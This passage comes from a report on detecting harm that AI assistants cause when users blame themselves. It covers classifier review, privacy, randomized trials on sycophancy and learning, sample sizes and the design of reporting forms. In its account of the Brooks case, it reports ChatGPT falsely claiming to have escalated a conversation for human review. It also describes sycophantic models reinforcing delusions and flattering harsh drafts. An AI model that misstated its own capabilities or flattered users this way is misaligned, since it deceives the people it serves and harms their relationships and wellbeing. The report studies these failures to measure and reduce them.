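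People can read only a small part of what classifiers flag. Reviewing the 10,790 alarms at five minutes each would take about 900 hours. At 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues use as a conservative estimate for a large chatbot, the same classifier would raise more than a million alarms a day, enough to occupy over 11,000 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to search millions of ChatGPT messages and couldn't keep up.

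That is a serious problem for helping someone in danger, because a reviewer has to find the right conversation in time. It matters much less for estimating how often an assistant gives harmful advice, which requires only a random sample of a few thousand conversations.

### What the records leave out

An assistant's log usually ends with the advice, before any harm that follows from it. A human reviewer and a classifier could therefore agree about the conversation of the woman who quarrelled with her sister, and both miss the harm. This means that agreement with human reviewers isn't enough to validate a classifier.

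The survey in the previous section offers a better check because it asks respondents for permission to read their conversations. Suppose reviewers read the survey answers and conversations together and conclude that the assistant harmed 300 respondents. If the classifier flags 15 of those 300 from the conversations alone, its detection rate is 5%. A developer could then use 5% in the correction formula instead of an 80% rate based on cases where users had already expressed regret.

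If the woman returns a week later to ask how to apologise to someone who has blocked her, a classifier that processes only the new conversation will classify it as a reasonable request for help. Linking her conversations would show that the assistant's earlier answer led to the new problem, but it would also create a detailed record of her private life.

Embarrassed users may delete conversations that show harm. A court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep even deleted conversations, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*. The company challenged the order and said that access required "strict legal protocols", so researchers could hardly rely on such records. Sampling conversations soon after they happen avoids some deletions but misses regret that comes later.

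A classifier may also make the same mistakes as the assistant. If a model rates a harsh message as fair when helping a user, it may do so again when the developer uses it to grade the conversation. Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to grade Claude, and their check on 50 conversations was too small to rule this out. To test for it, a developer could write 200 conversations in which an assistant praises cruel or reckless drafts, mix them into the sample, and count how many each grading model flags. Classifiers can underestimate even obvious dangers, and a user's quiet regret over a message to a sister is much easier to underestimate. OpenAI has said that when ChatGPT failed to block content it should have blocked, the usual reason was that the classifier had underestimated its severity.

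### The privacy objection

People confide in assistants partly because they think nobody else is listening. Cox (2026) revealed in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the replies. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the prompts doubted that users imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Anthropic also confirmed that it uses human review to improve its models.

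A search for hidden harm would be at least as intrusive as those contractors' work on improving answers, because it would pick out the conversations people are most ashamed of. Users who learn of it may stop confiding, and the records would then no longer show their problems. The sister also appears in the conversation, and nobody has asked her permission to search it.

Summaries like Clio's partly resolve this objection because analysts don't have to read the conversations. But somebody has to read a few of them to check the classifier. Sharma and colleagues say that nobody viewed user data without permission, and they drew their test conversations from ones that users had rated. This respects users' choices, but it means they checked the classifiers on conversations from people who give feedback. They then applied them mostly to people who don't, the group that matters most for detecting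 self-blamed harm.

A developer can reduce this problem by asking a random sample of users for permission in advance. The request should be separate from the general terms of service and follow the same rules as the monthly wellbeing questions. Ashamed users may again refuse more often, so the developer should compare how often users who agree and users who refuse ask the assistant for personal advice, using totals that identify nobody.

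Data donation gives users more control because they export their own history, remove anything they would rather not share, and give the rest to researchers outside the company. A donated history can cover several months and more than one assistant, so researchers can see a problem getting worse. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed over a million words of ChatGPT conversation with the permission of the user, Allan Brooks, who had spent weeks in a delusional exchange. But an appeal for victims' conversations would miss most people who blame themselves, so researchers should invite a random sample of users to donate and say they are interested in everyday use.

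Outside researchers could also study a company's records without receiving them. They would send the company a definition of harm and a classifier, and the company would run the classifier and return only counts. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts, so other developers could already run the same search. Companies have reasons to refuse. Tamkin and colleagues admit that competition discourages companies from releasing data about how people use their products. An agreement should therefore let the researchers choose the definition of harm, check a random sample of consenting users' conversations themselves, and publish the result without the company's approval.

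## Running experiments when users cannot judge their own outcome

Surveys and conversation records can both miss harm when users believe the assistant helped them. Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister never regrets the message. She tells a survey that the assistant made things better, and her conversations contain only thanks. The survey could still record that her sister isn't speaking to her, but not why. Someone who practises maths with an assistant may have no event to report, because she gets the right answers and feels that she is learning.

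To detect this kind of harm, researchers have to randomly assign people to different conditions, measure the outcome themselves, for example with an exam, and compare the groups. Random assignment also addresses the confounding that can distort a survey. People who are already in a dispute are equally likely to land in either group, so a clear difference between large groups probably comes from the assistant.

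### Programmers who felt faster

The best-known gap between what users believe and what experiments measure comes from software development. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. They predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and estimated afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

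The programmers' own time records for each task contradicted their overall impression. But nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, so the difference is very hard for the person doing the work to notice. Asking experts wouldn't have corrected the mistake either, since experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of 39% and 38%.

The first trial tested the AI tools of early 2025, and the slowdown it found has probably gone. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less, but neither result was statistically significant. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some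 tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

Asking people is easier than running an experiment, but their answers are hard to trust. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured.

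### Practising well and learning less

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar gap in school mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions. Some practised with GPT-4 and some without it, and then all took an exam on their own. Students with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better than the others during practice and 17% worse in the exam, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026).

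Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication, reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, were overly optimistic about their learning. This left them poorly placed to complain. If the developer had asked whether the assistant was helping them learn, many would probably have said yes.

The harm depended on how the assistant behaved. Another group used a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a tutor. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such experiments, reports that this group scored only 0.01 standard deviations below the students without AI, while the group with unrestricted GPT-4 scored 0.19 below. But in another trial the survey describes, unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores on an unassisted exam by 0.34 standard deviations, and restricted access produced no significant gain.

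Several other recent trials found that AI helped. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students, whose teachers designed AI tools for their own courses, and found better results in supervised exams. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate-school entrance exam, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones. A developer therefore has to test people without its assistant to find out whether it makes them less skilled.

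It also has to decide which skills matter. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who can no longer navigate by the stars have lost a skill, but are no worse off if they have GPS.

### Advice that people prefer

The experiments closest to the case of the two sisters are about sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with an AI model for eight turns. They randomly gave half the participants a model that tended to endorse what they had done. On a seven-point scale, this group rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

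They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. According to a preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted the year before, participants rated its answers 9% higher. A team that chose between the two models by user ratings would have picked the one that made people less willing to reconcile.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. The effects were larger, and willingness to repair the relationship fell by 28% or 21%. The effects were the same whether participants thought the advice came from a person or an AI, so a label saying "written by AI" would probably not protect users.

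All three experiments measured what people said they would do, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. Some of the 800 participants may have been right not to apologise, since the researchers heard only their side of the story. In the imagined conflicts, the comparison answers agreed with Reddit users that the participant was in the wrong, so part of the difference could come from criticism in one group rather than flattery in the other.

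A later paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. One conversation with the sycophantic AI didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral AI. This doesn't contradict the result on apologies, which is a different measure, but it suggests that the choice of comparison matters a lot.

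### Trials that last for weeks

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their wellbeing had changed no more than the control group's. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, people who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had not. The same was true of suggestions about hobbies, so feeling helped was not evidence that advice on a personal problem had done any particular good.

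In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to eager for a relationship. People initially rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. People also became sadder about ending their conversations over the four weeks, especially with the warmer versions. Warmth had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

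Participants who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once suggests that the emotional group missed a benefit rather than being harmed. Relative to those people, the political group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same. This comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random.

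*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that assigned 981 people to one of nine combinations of topic and text or voice, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Because the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, either change could have come from the season or the holidays. People who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they had chosen how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round.

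*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long study in which loneliness fell among both chatbot users and the control group. Participants underestimated how much a chatbot would reduce their loneliness, so people can misjudge benefits as well as harms.

The longer trial by Ibrahim and colleagues did detect a harm. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans had either 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or no conversations. People with the sycophantic AI felt better after their conversations, but rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The two groups spent as much time with other people as each other and felt equally well understood by them. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so the finding needs to be replicated. But few of these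 people would have complained about the AI. When 500 others tried all three styles, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one.

### What a developer could test

The most direct experiment changes one of the assistant's behaviours, which gives the comparison that the definition of harm requires. For example, when users ask for a message to a relative, the assistant could first ask a random half of them about the relative's circumstances.

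A developer can instead withhold a feature, such as the assistant's memory of earlier conversations, from a random group for several months. This measures the effect of the whole feature, so it is better suited to studying dependence and lost skills. Some people in the group will switch to another company's assistant. The developer should still compare people by their assigned group, because those who switch will differ from those who don't. If half the group switches and gets the same effect elsewhere, a true difference of two percentage points will appear as a difference of one point.

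The outcome should be something that a contented user can't get wrong:

| Harm | What a contented user might say | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bad relationship advice | "It helped me stand up for myself" | Whether the two people are in touch a month later |
| Lost skills | "My letters are better now" | The quality of a letter the user writes alone |
| Unchecked errors at work | "It saves me hours" | Errors that a second person finds in finished work |
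| Dependence | "I could stop any time" | How the user copes with a week without the assistant |
| False beliefs | "I've learned a lot" | Answers to a quiz about checkable facts |

Whoever marks the letters or looks for errors shouldn't know which group the user was in.

Regret is a useful extra measure because people can regret a decision without blaming the assistant, but choosing when to measure it is difficult. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gave 992 people relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days, then asked how much they regretted their decisions and the information they had shared. Personalised versions of the AI produced no more regret than an ordinary one. But the researchers asked straight after the last conversation, before most consequences could have appeared. Every group also got advice from an AI, so the result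 doesn't show whether the advice itself leads to regret.

A developer could ask users "If you could go back, would you send the same message?" on the same day, after a month and after three months. The woman with the sister might say yes on the first evening and no a month later. Some people will regret good decisions, but that should happen about equally in both groups. Asking about regret can't detect false beliefs that people still hold, so it can't replace the quiz.

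### How many users a trial needs

Suppose 5% of users who ask for help with a message fall out with someone in the following month, and the developer wants to know whether a new version raises this to 5.5%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the versions are equally safe, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power).

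n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.051975) ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 31,200

The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| Rise in the rate of harm | Users per group |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 430 |
| 5% to 6% | 8,100 |
| 5% to 5.5% | 31,200 |
| 0.1% to 0.11% | 1.6 million |

The required sample size counts only people whose outcome the developer learns. If only one in five users answers the follow-up, detecting the rise to 5.5% therefore requires about 156,000 users per group.

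The published trials are far too small to detect a small increase in harm. Luettgau and colleagues found that about 6% to 8% of participants had become clinically more depressed or anxious, with similar rates in every group. If their nine groups were about equal in size, the difference in rates between the hobby group and everyone else has a margin of error of more than three percentage points, so advice from the AI could have made two people in every hundred worse without the trial detecting it. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a large enough trial, but outside researchers usually can't.

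### Dropout, short trials and averages

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if people drop out. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested an AI tutor with British pupils preparing for science exams. Pupils with the tutor scored about 2.6 marks (0.33 standard deviations) higher than the control group. But only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test also took the last one, and more dropped out of the control group (33.2%) than the tutored group (27.7%). The tutor's real advantage was larger than measured if the missing control pupils were mostly those who had stopped revising, and smaller if they were mostly strong pupils who didn't want to take another test.

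Even when dropout rates are equal, the comparison can be biased because different kinds of people may leave each group. Akbulut and colleagues lost similar shares of each group and analysed only people who completed all five days. *StudentBench* excluded unfinished sessions, so a student who gave up because the tutor confused her would not have counted against the tutor. Ibrahim and colleagues included people who had left, using a statistical method that assumes the available data can account for who went missing. That assumption could fail if people stop answering out of shame about something that happened after their last reply. A developer should therefore prefer outcomes it can get for everyone, such as exam results, and pay people well for the final survey.

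The wellbeing trials also lasted four weeks at most. If Kirk and colleagues had stopped after one day, they would have concluded that people clearly preferred the warmer AI. The effects of lost skills and false beliefs may take years to appear. One solution is to randomly assign a few thousand volunteers to different versions of the assistant for a year or more and test them every few months.

An average can improve while a minority is harmed. Suppose a new version raises the wellbeing of 95% of users by 1 point and lowers that of the other 5% by 10 points:

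average change = 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = +0.45

The developer would see an improvement. It should therefore decide in advance what counts as a serious decline and compare the share of people in each group who suffer one.

Kirk and colleagues did something similar. The AI's warmth made no difference to average wellbeing. Across all participants, 23% liked the AI less over time but became sadder about leaving it. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if they also talked about emotional matters. The researchers call this pattern a sign of dependency, but it is a trend in people's ratings, not a diagnosis.

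### Testing a suspected harm on people

Researchers can't ethically give people advice they expect to end a marriage. Cheng and colleagues kept to fairly minor conflicts in their live conversations. Luettgau and colleagues had a second model check every answer and replace any that looked harmful. Without this check, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such answer. Akbulut and colleagues noticed in a pilot that their AI was heightening people's emotions, and changed its instructions before the main trial. These were the right decisions, but they made the trials safer than ordinary use, so the reassuring results may not apply to the public.

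A developer can avoid much of this problem by testing an improvement. A random group gets a version that the developer hopes is safer, while everyone else keeps the current assistant. Unless the new version turns out to be more harmful, the trial exposes nobody to more risk than users already face. This is acceptable only while there is real doubt about which version is better. If the developer already has good evidence that the new version prevents harm, everyone should get it.

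Participants should still give consent. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), an ethics board approved the study, and participants explicitly consented to the analysis of their individual data and received $100. Telling people that a trial is about bad advice would change how they use the assistant, so the developer could say that it is comparing versions and explain the details afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues did this, and then let participants have their data deleted. Someone independent of the product team should review the results as they come in and be able to stop the trial.

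Developers already try out new versions on some of their users, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Critics may object that a trial that measures harm is still an experiment on the public, but it adds consent and a follow-up to this practice.

### Finding out whom participants blame

These trials rarely measure whom people blame when things go badly. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about blame for the other person in the conflict, and Akbulut and colleagues asked about regret. Neither question distinguishes people who blame themselves from those who blame the AI.

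It would take only two more questions at the follow-up, the ones about causes and complaints from the survey described earlier. Combined with random assignment, they could reveal whom people blame for harm that the assistant really caused. Suppose 31,000 users get the current assistant and another 31,000 get a version that asks about the other person before it drafts a message. The numbers here are invented:

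| | Current version | Version that asks first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell out with someone | 1,860 | 1,550 | 310 |
| Of these, blamed something they did | 1,200 | 960 | 240 |
| Of these, blamed advice they received | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| Of these, complained to the developer | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Nobody can identify the 310 people who would have stayed on good terms if they had used the other version. But the last column suggests that about three-quarters of them (240, give or take about 90) blamed themselves and about a tenth (30, give or take about 30) blamed the advice. A precise answer would require a much larger trial.

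The calculation also assumes that the new version changes how many people fall out, but not whom they blame for it. That may be wrong. If the assistant had asked the woman how her sister was doing and she still hadn't mentioned the lost job, she would have had one more reason to blame herself.

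## Designing reports that do not require the user to know who was at fault

A better report form might detect some of the harm that users blame on themselves, and it would cost far less than a trial with 62,000 users. One reason to keep expectations low is that Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, knew that ChatGPT had harmed him and told OpenAI so several times, with no visible result.

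In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he broke free of these beliefs after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini chatbot. He felt betrayed by the technology, but he also worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder, so he didn't see ChatGPT as the only possible cause.

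Brooks first tried to report the problem in the chat itself. According to Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ChatGPT told Brooks that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI, and a few hours later that it had marked the conversation for human review. Neither claim was true, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't request a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. A less persistent user would have stopped there, believing that OpenAI had the report.

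Brooks then wrote to the support staff. Their first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. He asked them to pass his report to the safety or legal team. They sent a general message about why users should approach ChatGPT critically and suggested clicking thumbs-down on bad answers, which is poor advice for someone who already wonders whether the fault was his. He wrote again with excerpts from the conversation, and still saw no sign that anyone able to change the product had read them.

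Adler later ran the conversation through some safety classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and published. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers rated more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique. Adler told Nolan that this signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the model responds to people in distress.

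The percentages come from one conversation that Adler already knew had gone badly, so they don't show how many harmless conversations the same classifiers would flag. But false alarms matter much less once a user has sent a report. In the earlier example, only 7.4% of the classifier's alarms were correct, because just one conversation in 1,000 was harmful. If the developer ran the same classifier on 1,000 conversations that users had reported, half of them harmful, it would flag 400 of the harmful ones and 5 of the harmless ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be correct. OpenAI had a detailed complaint and a tool for checking it, but apparently never used the tool to do so.

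### Reporting what happened and leaving the cause to others

Brooks could say what ChatGPT had done wrong, but drug, vaccine and aviation safety systems also collect reports from people who can't say what went wrong. A patient can report a suspected drug reaction without proving that the drug caused it. The US vaccine reporting system, VAERS, accepts reports of health problems that follow a vaccination, whatever the cause, and analysts look for problems that appear more often than expected. Dai and colleagues give the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Doctors noticed the first cases, and researchers later used VAERS reports to find that the extra risk mainly affected younger men, a pattern that no single patient or doctor had to know about.

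A developer can't copy this directly, because people get few vaccinations and remember when they had them. Someone who uses an assistant every day could truthfully report almost any event as having happened after they used it. A form for assistants therefore has to be limited to events that concern something the user had already discussed with the assistant. This narrows the reports without requiring anyone to say what caused the event.

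Aviation is a better model for collecting reports from people who blame themselves. NASA runs the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration, and pilots use it to report their own mistakes, among other things. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that aviation reporting can include limited immunity from enforcement, so that people are less afraid of punishment. This gives a pilot who thinks he was at fault an extra reason to report. His account is useful even if he was at fault, because investigators may find that a confusing chart led 50 other pilots into the same mistake. Similarly, reports from 100 people who blame themselves for sending a draft unchanged could reveal that an assistant keeps praising harsh drafts.

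Most users of AI assistants face no penalty, and immunity from punishment does not reduce shame. Immunity could help at work, though. An employee who finds that an assistant invented a figure in a report already sent to a client might tell her employer if it had promised not to discipline staff who report such errors promptly. The employer could then report the pattern of errors to the developer without naming anyone.

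### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues borrow from these schemes in their proposal for aggregated individual reporting. An administrator would collect reports about one AI system over time, and certain results would lead to action. In the June 2026 version of their paper, they say they know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so the evidence has to come from similar projects.

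The reporters can be users, people close to them, or people affected by someone else's use, such as patients whose doctors use an AI note-taker. Three kinds of organisation could run the reporting scheme. A developer knows when it changed the product and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore or hide what it learns. An organisation that buys the system, such as a hospital, can change how its staff use it and push the supplier for corrections. An outside body can bring pressure through the news media or the courts, but it knows little beyond what the reports contain, and its funding may run out. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a well-regarded browser extension for auditing Uber. The extension no longer exists.

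The proposal differs from an ordinary complaints desk because it pools reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints about banks to the companies, which must respond to each one. As far as Dai and colleagues know, the pooled complaints have never led to enforcement or legislation, although academics have found worrying patterns in them. VAERS staff, by contrast, continually look for patterns across reports. If a developer had sent a polite reply to the woman who quarrelled with her sister and then closed the case, it would have handled her complaint without learning anything about its assistant.

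The administrator should decide in advance what result will trigger action. One approach, which Dai and colleagues developed for detecting unfair treatment of a group, is to assume a limit on how much people's willingness to report can vary, and act only when the reports exceed what that variation could explain. Suppose two versions of an assistant have equal numbers of users, and users of the new version may be up to 1.5 times as willing to report. If the versions are equally harmful, the new one could still account for this share of the reports:

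largest share without extra harm = 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 1) = 60%

If the administrator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, at least 69 of the first 100 reports would need to be about the new version before the administrator could conclude that it does more harm. An administrator who repeats the test every day needs a stricter threshold, because each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. Sequential tests provide such thresholds.

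Self-blame can make the method nearly useless for comparing how common different harms are. In this report's first example, people were twelve times as likely to trace a harm to the assistant in one case as in the other. An administrator who allowed for a difference that large could conclude that one harm was more common than another only if it accounted for more than 92% of the reports (12 ÷ 13). Comparing two versions of an assistant on the same harm is much more promising.

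The larger difficulty is that the scheme depends on people who "feel that they may have experienced something problematic". This requires less than believing that the system caused harm, so many users who are merely uneasy would qualify. But the woman with the sister would have nothing to report about the assistant, because she thinks the problem was her own haste.

Two of the projects that Dai and colleagues discuss suggest ways around this. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla used a browser extension called RegretsReporter to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of them, and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected. People can regret something and still think it was their own fault, so the word "regret" suits self-blame better than "problem" or "harm" does. However, it is easier to admit to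 watching a bad video than to more personal regrets, such as falling out with a sister.

The other project is a hospital system's study of an AI tool that writes up doctors' appointments. Reports there can include the tool's text and the doctor's edits as well as free-text comments. The edits record errors that a doctor corrected without complaining. A developer could compare an assistant's draft with the version a user sent, if the user agreed to share it. This would miss people who sent the draft unchanged.

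### Flaw reports and adverse event reports

Longpre and colleagues (2025) instead propose that people who find a flaw in an AI system disclose it to those who can fix it. Dai and colleagues regard the two proposals as complementary. They say that Longpre's includes a checklist and a sample reporting procedure, but that flaw disclosure alone doesn't pool reports or tie the results to action. Bommasani and colleagues add that outside researchers need legal protection, because companies' terms of service often prohibit testing for flaws. They also want findings to reach several developers at once, since many models share weaknesses.

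A researcher can report a flaw in an assistant without finding anyone it harmed, which helps when users blame themselves and so see no flaw to report. If the researcher gives an assistant 50 cruel drafts addressed to relatives and it praises 40 of them, the developer can learn about the fault that hurt the woman even if she never complains. The developer wouldn't learn how many people had sent such messages or what happened afterward.

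Bommasani and colleagues recommend a government system for reporting adverse events, meaning harmful or unintended outcomes. Developers would have to report them, and users could do so voluntarily. The system would start with a small set of narrowly defined harms, because broad criteria in other fields have made useful reports hard to find, and officials would extend the list as they learned more. Starting narrowly is reasonable for an agency with limited staff, but officials would probably begin with harms to life, property or finances. Harms that users blame on themselves might never produce enough reports to be added.

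One of their suggestions would be risky here. They propose that a developer could avoid some mandatory reporting by testing enough before release and publishing a summary. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did well in the company's tests, so such an exemption could remove the reporting duty where it is most needed.

| Design | What the reporter has to supply | What the woman would send |
|---|---|---|
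| Vaccine-style reporting | An event and its date | Her sister's silence, if the form covers relationships |
| Aggregated individual reporting | A sense that something was problematic | Probably nothing |
| Flaw disclosure | A fault in the system | Nothing, though a researcher might report the fault |
| California's proposed adverse event system | An event on a defined list | Nothing, unless the list includes broken relationships |

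### A form for people who think it was their fault

A developer could combine the best parts of these systems in a short form:

1. Has something gone badly in a matter you discussed with the assistant? Please tell us even if you think it was your own mistake.
2. What happened, and roughly when?
3. What had the assistant said or written, and what did you do with it?
4. Are you reporting for yourself or for somebody else?
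5. May a reviewer read the conversation?

The questions follow the same principle as the event questions in the survey, but a form reaches only people who open it. Question 1 includes its second sentence because a user who blames herself may assume that the developer doesn't want to hear from her. Nobody seems to have tested such a sentence on an AI product. A developer could show this form to a random half of users and its usual "Report a problem" form to the rest, then compare how many harms reviewers confirm from each. Comparing the number of reports would favor a form that attracted more mistaken reports.

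The assistant could also offer the form, for example by asking a user who writes "I should never have sent it" whether she would like to send the conversation to the developer. This would reach people who would never search for a form, but only if the assistant can actually send the report. After the Brooks case, Adler recommended giving chatbots an accurate list of their own features and regularly testing whether they describe those features honestly. An assistant that cannot file a report should say so and link to a working report form.

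Relatives may report harm that the user can't see or is in no state to report. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes a mother who told the US Federal Trade Commission that her son had suffered a "delusional breakdown" and that ChatGPT had advised him to ignore his parents and stop taking his medication. Hers was one of only seven complaints the agency had received about chatbots causing or worsening delusions.

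Clinicians also see cases. Two psychiatrists who co-wrote *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) had met patients in British clinics whose emerging psychosis or mania seemed to involve a similar pattern of mutual reinforcement with a chatbot. The paper warns that it is hard to infer cause from anecdotal reports. Still, a clinician can ask every new patient about chatbots, whether or not the patient thinks they matter. Teachers might notice pupils who hand in fluent essays but can't write a paragraph in class, although there is little evidence yet on how well teachers would report this.

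Reports from people other than the user can be mistaken or misused. A parent may blame a chatbot for an illness that was already developing, and relatives rarely have a copy of the conversation. A controlling partner could also file a report to find out what someone has told an assistant. The developer should therefore accept the report but reveal nothing about the user's account, including whether it exists. It should also check whether several reports concern the same person, since four reports from one family could otherwise be counted as four cases.

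People may need months before they can face what happened. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) describes Michael Lines, who is suing OpenAI over a religious mania that he says almost killed him. He needed six months before he was ready to read his own logs. A report button beside each answer would not help someone in his position, and neither would a form that accepts only recent events.

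For ordinary advice, the assistant could ask after drafting a message, "Would you like us to check in a month how this went?" Users who agree would get one email. Email is safer than a prompt in the chat, since Lines alleges that when he logged back in from hospital, ChatGPT tried to draw him back into the delusion. The woman might well accept on the evening of the quarrel, when she expected the message to work, and a month later she would have an easy way to say that it hadn't. People who feel foolish can still ignore the email, so this voluntary reporting doesn't replace a follow-up of randomly chosen users.

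Finally, developers should tell people who report a problem what was done about it. In the diagnostic survey mentioned earlier, a common reason for not reporting was the belief that it would do no good. Dai and colleagues suggest contacting the people who noticed a problem and publishing the changes that followed. They also cite research in which people were unsure whether an algorithm's behaviour counted as harm when they didn't know what others had experienced. A reply such as "212 people told us about messages that came across more harshly than they meant, and we have changed how drafts are checked" would help reduce that uncertainty without telling anyone whom to blame for a particular quarrel.

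### When more reports do not mean more harm

A form that doesn't ask about fault will collect many events that the assistant had nothing to do with. Suppose a million people a month ask for help with a message, 5% of them would fall out with someone anyway, and 1% of those who fall out send a report. The developer gets 500 reports a month about an assistant that does no harm. Now compare two changes:

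| | People who fall out | Share who report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50,000 | 1% | 500 |
| The assistant gets worse | 55,000 | 1% | 550 |
| People become readier to report | 50,000 | 1.1% | 550 |

The developer can't tell from the count whether the assistant has damaged another 5,000 relationships or none. A news story could easily prompt more reports without any new damage, as the television programme about strip searches did.

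Asking for the date of the event helps developers interpret a surge of reports after a news story. Many of those reports will describe events from months earlier, and a developer that counts reports by event date won't mistake them for a sudden fault in the latest version. But the story will also prompt reports of recent events, so counting this way removes only part of the surge. This is another reason to compare versions randomly assigned to users during the same weeks, since both groups will have seen the same news.

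Some people will also send false reports. Dai and colleagues mention review bombing, in which a crowd floods a site with hostile reviews, and note that complaints about content moderation vary widely in quality. Reading the conversation, with permission, can show whether a report matches what the assistant wrote, but not whether the sister really stopped answering.

Nobody can calculate a rate from reports, even honest ones, without knowing how many people could have reported. Developers have these figures but outside administrators don't, so a developer that takes part in an independent scheme should publish how many people used each version and roughly what they used it for. Otherwise, 500 reports about one assistant and 50 about another may mean only that the first has ten times as many users.

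### What the law requires in December 2026

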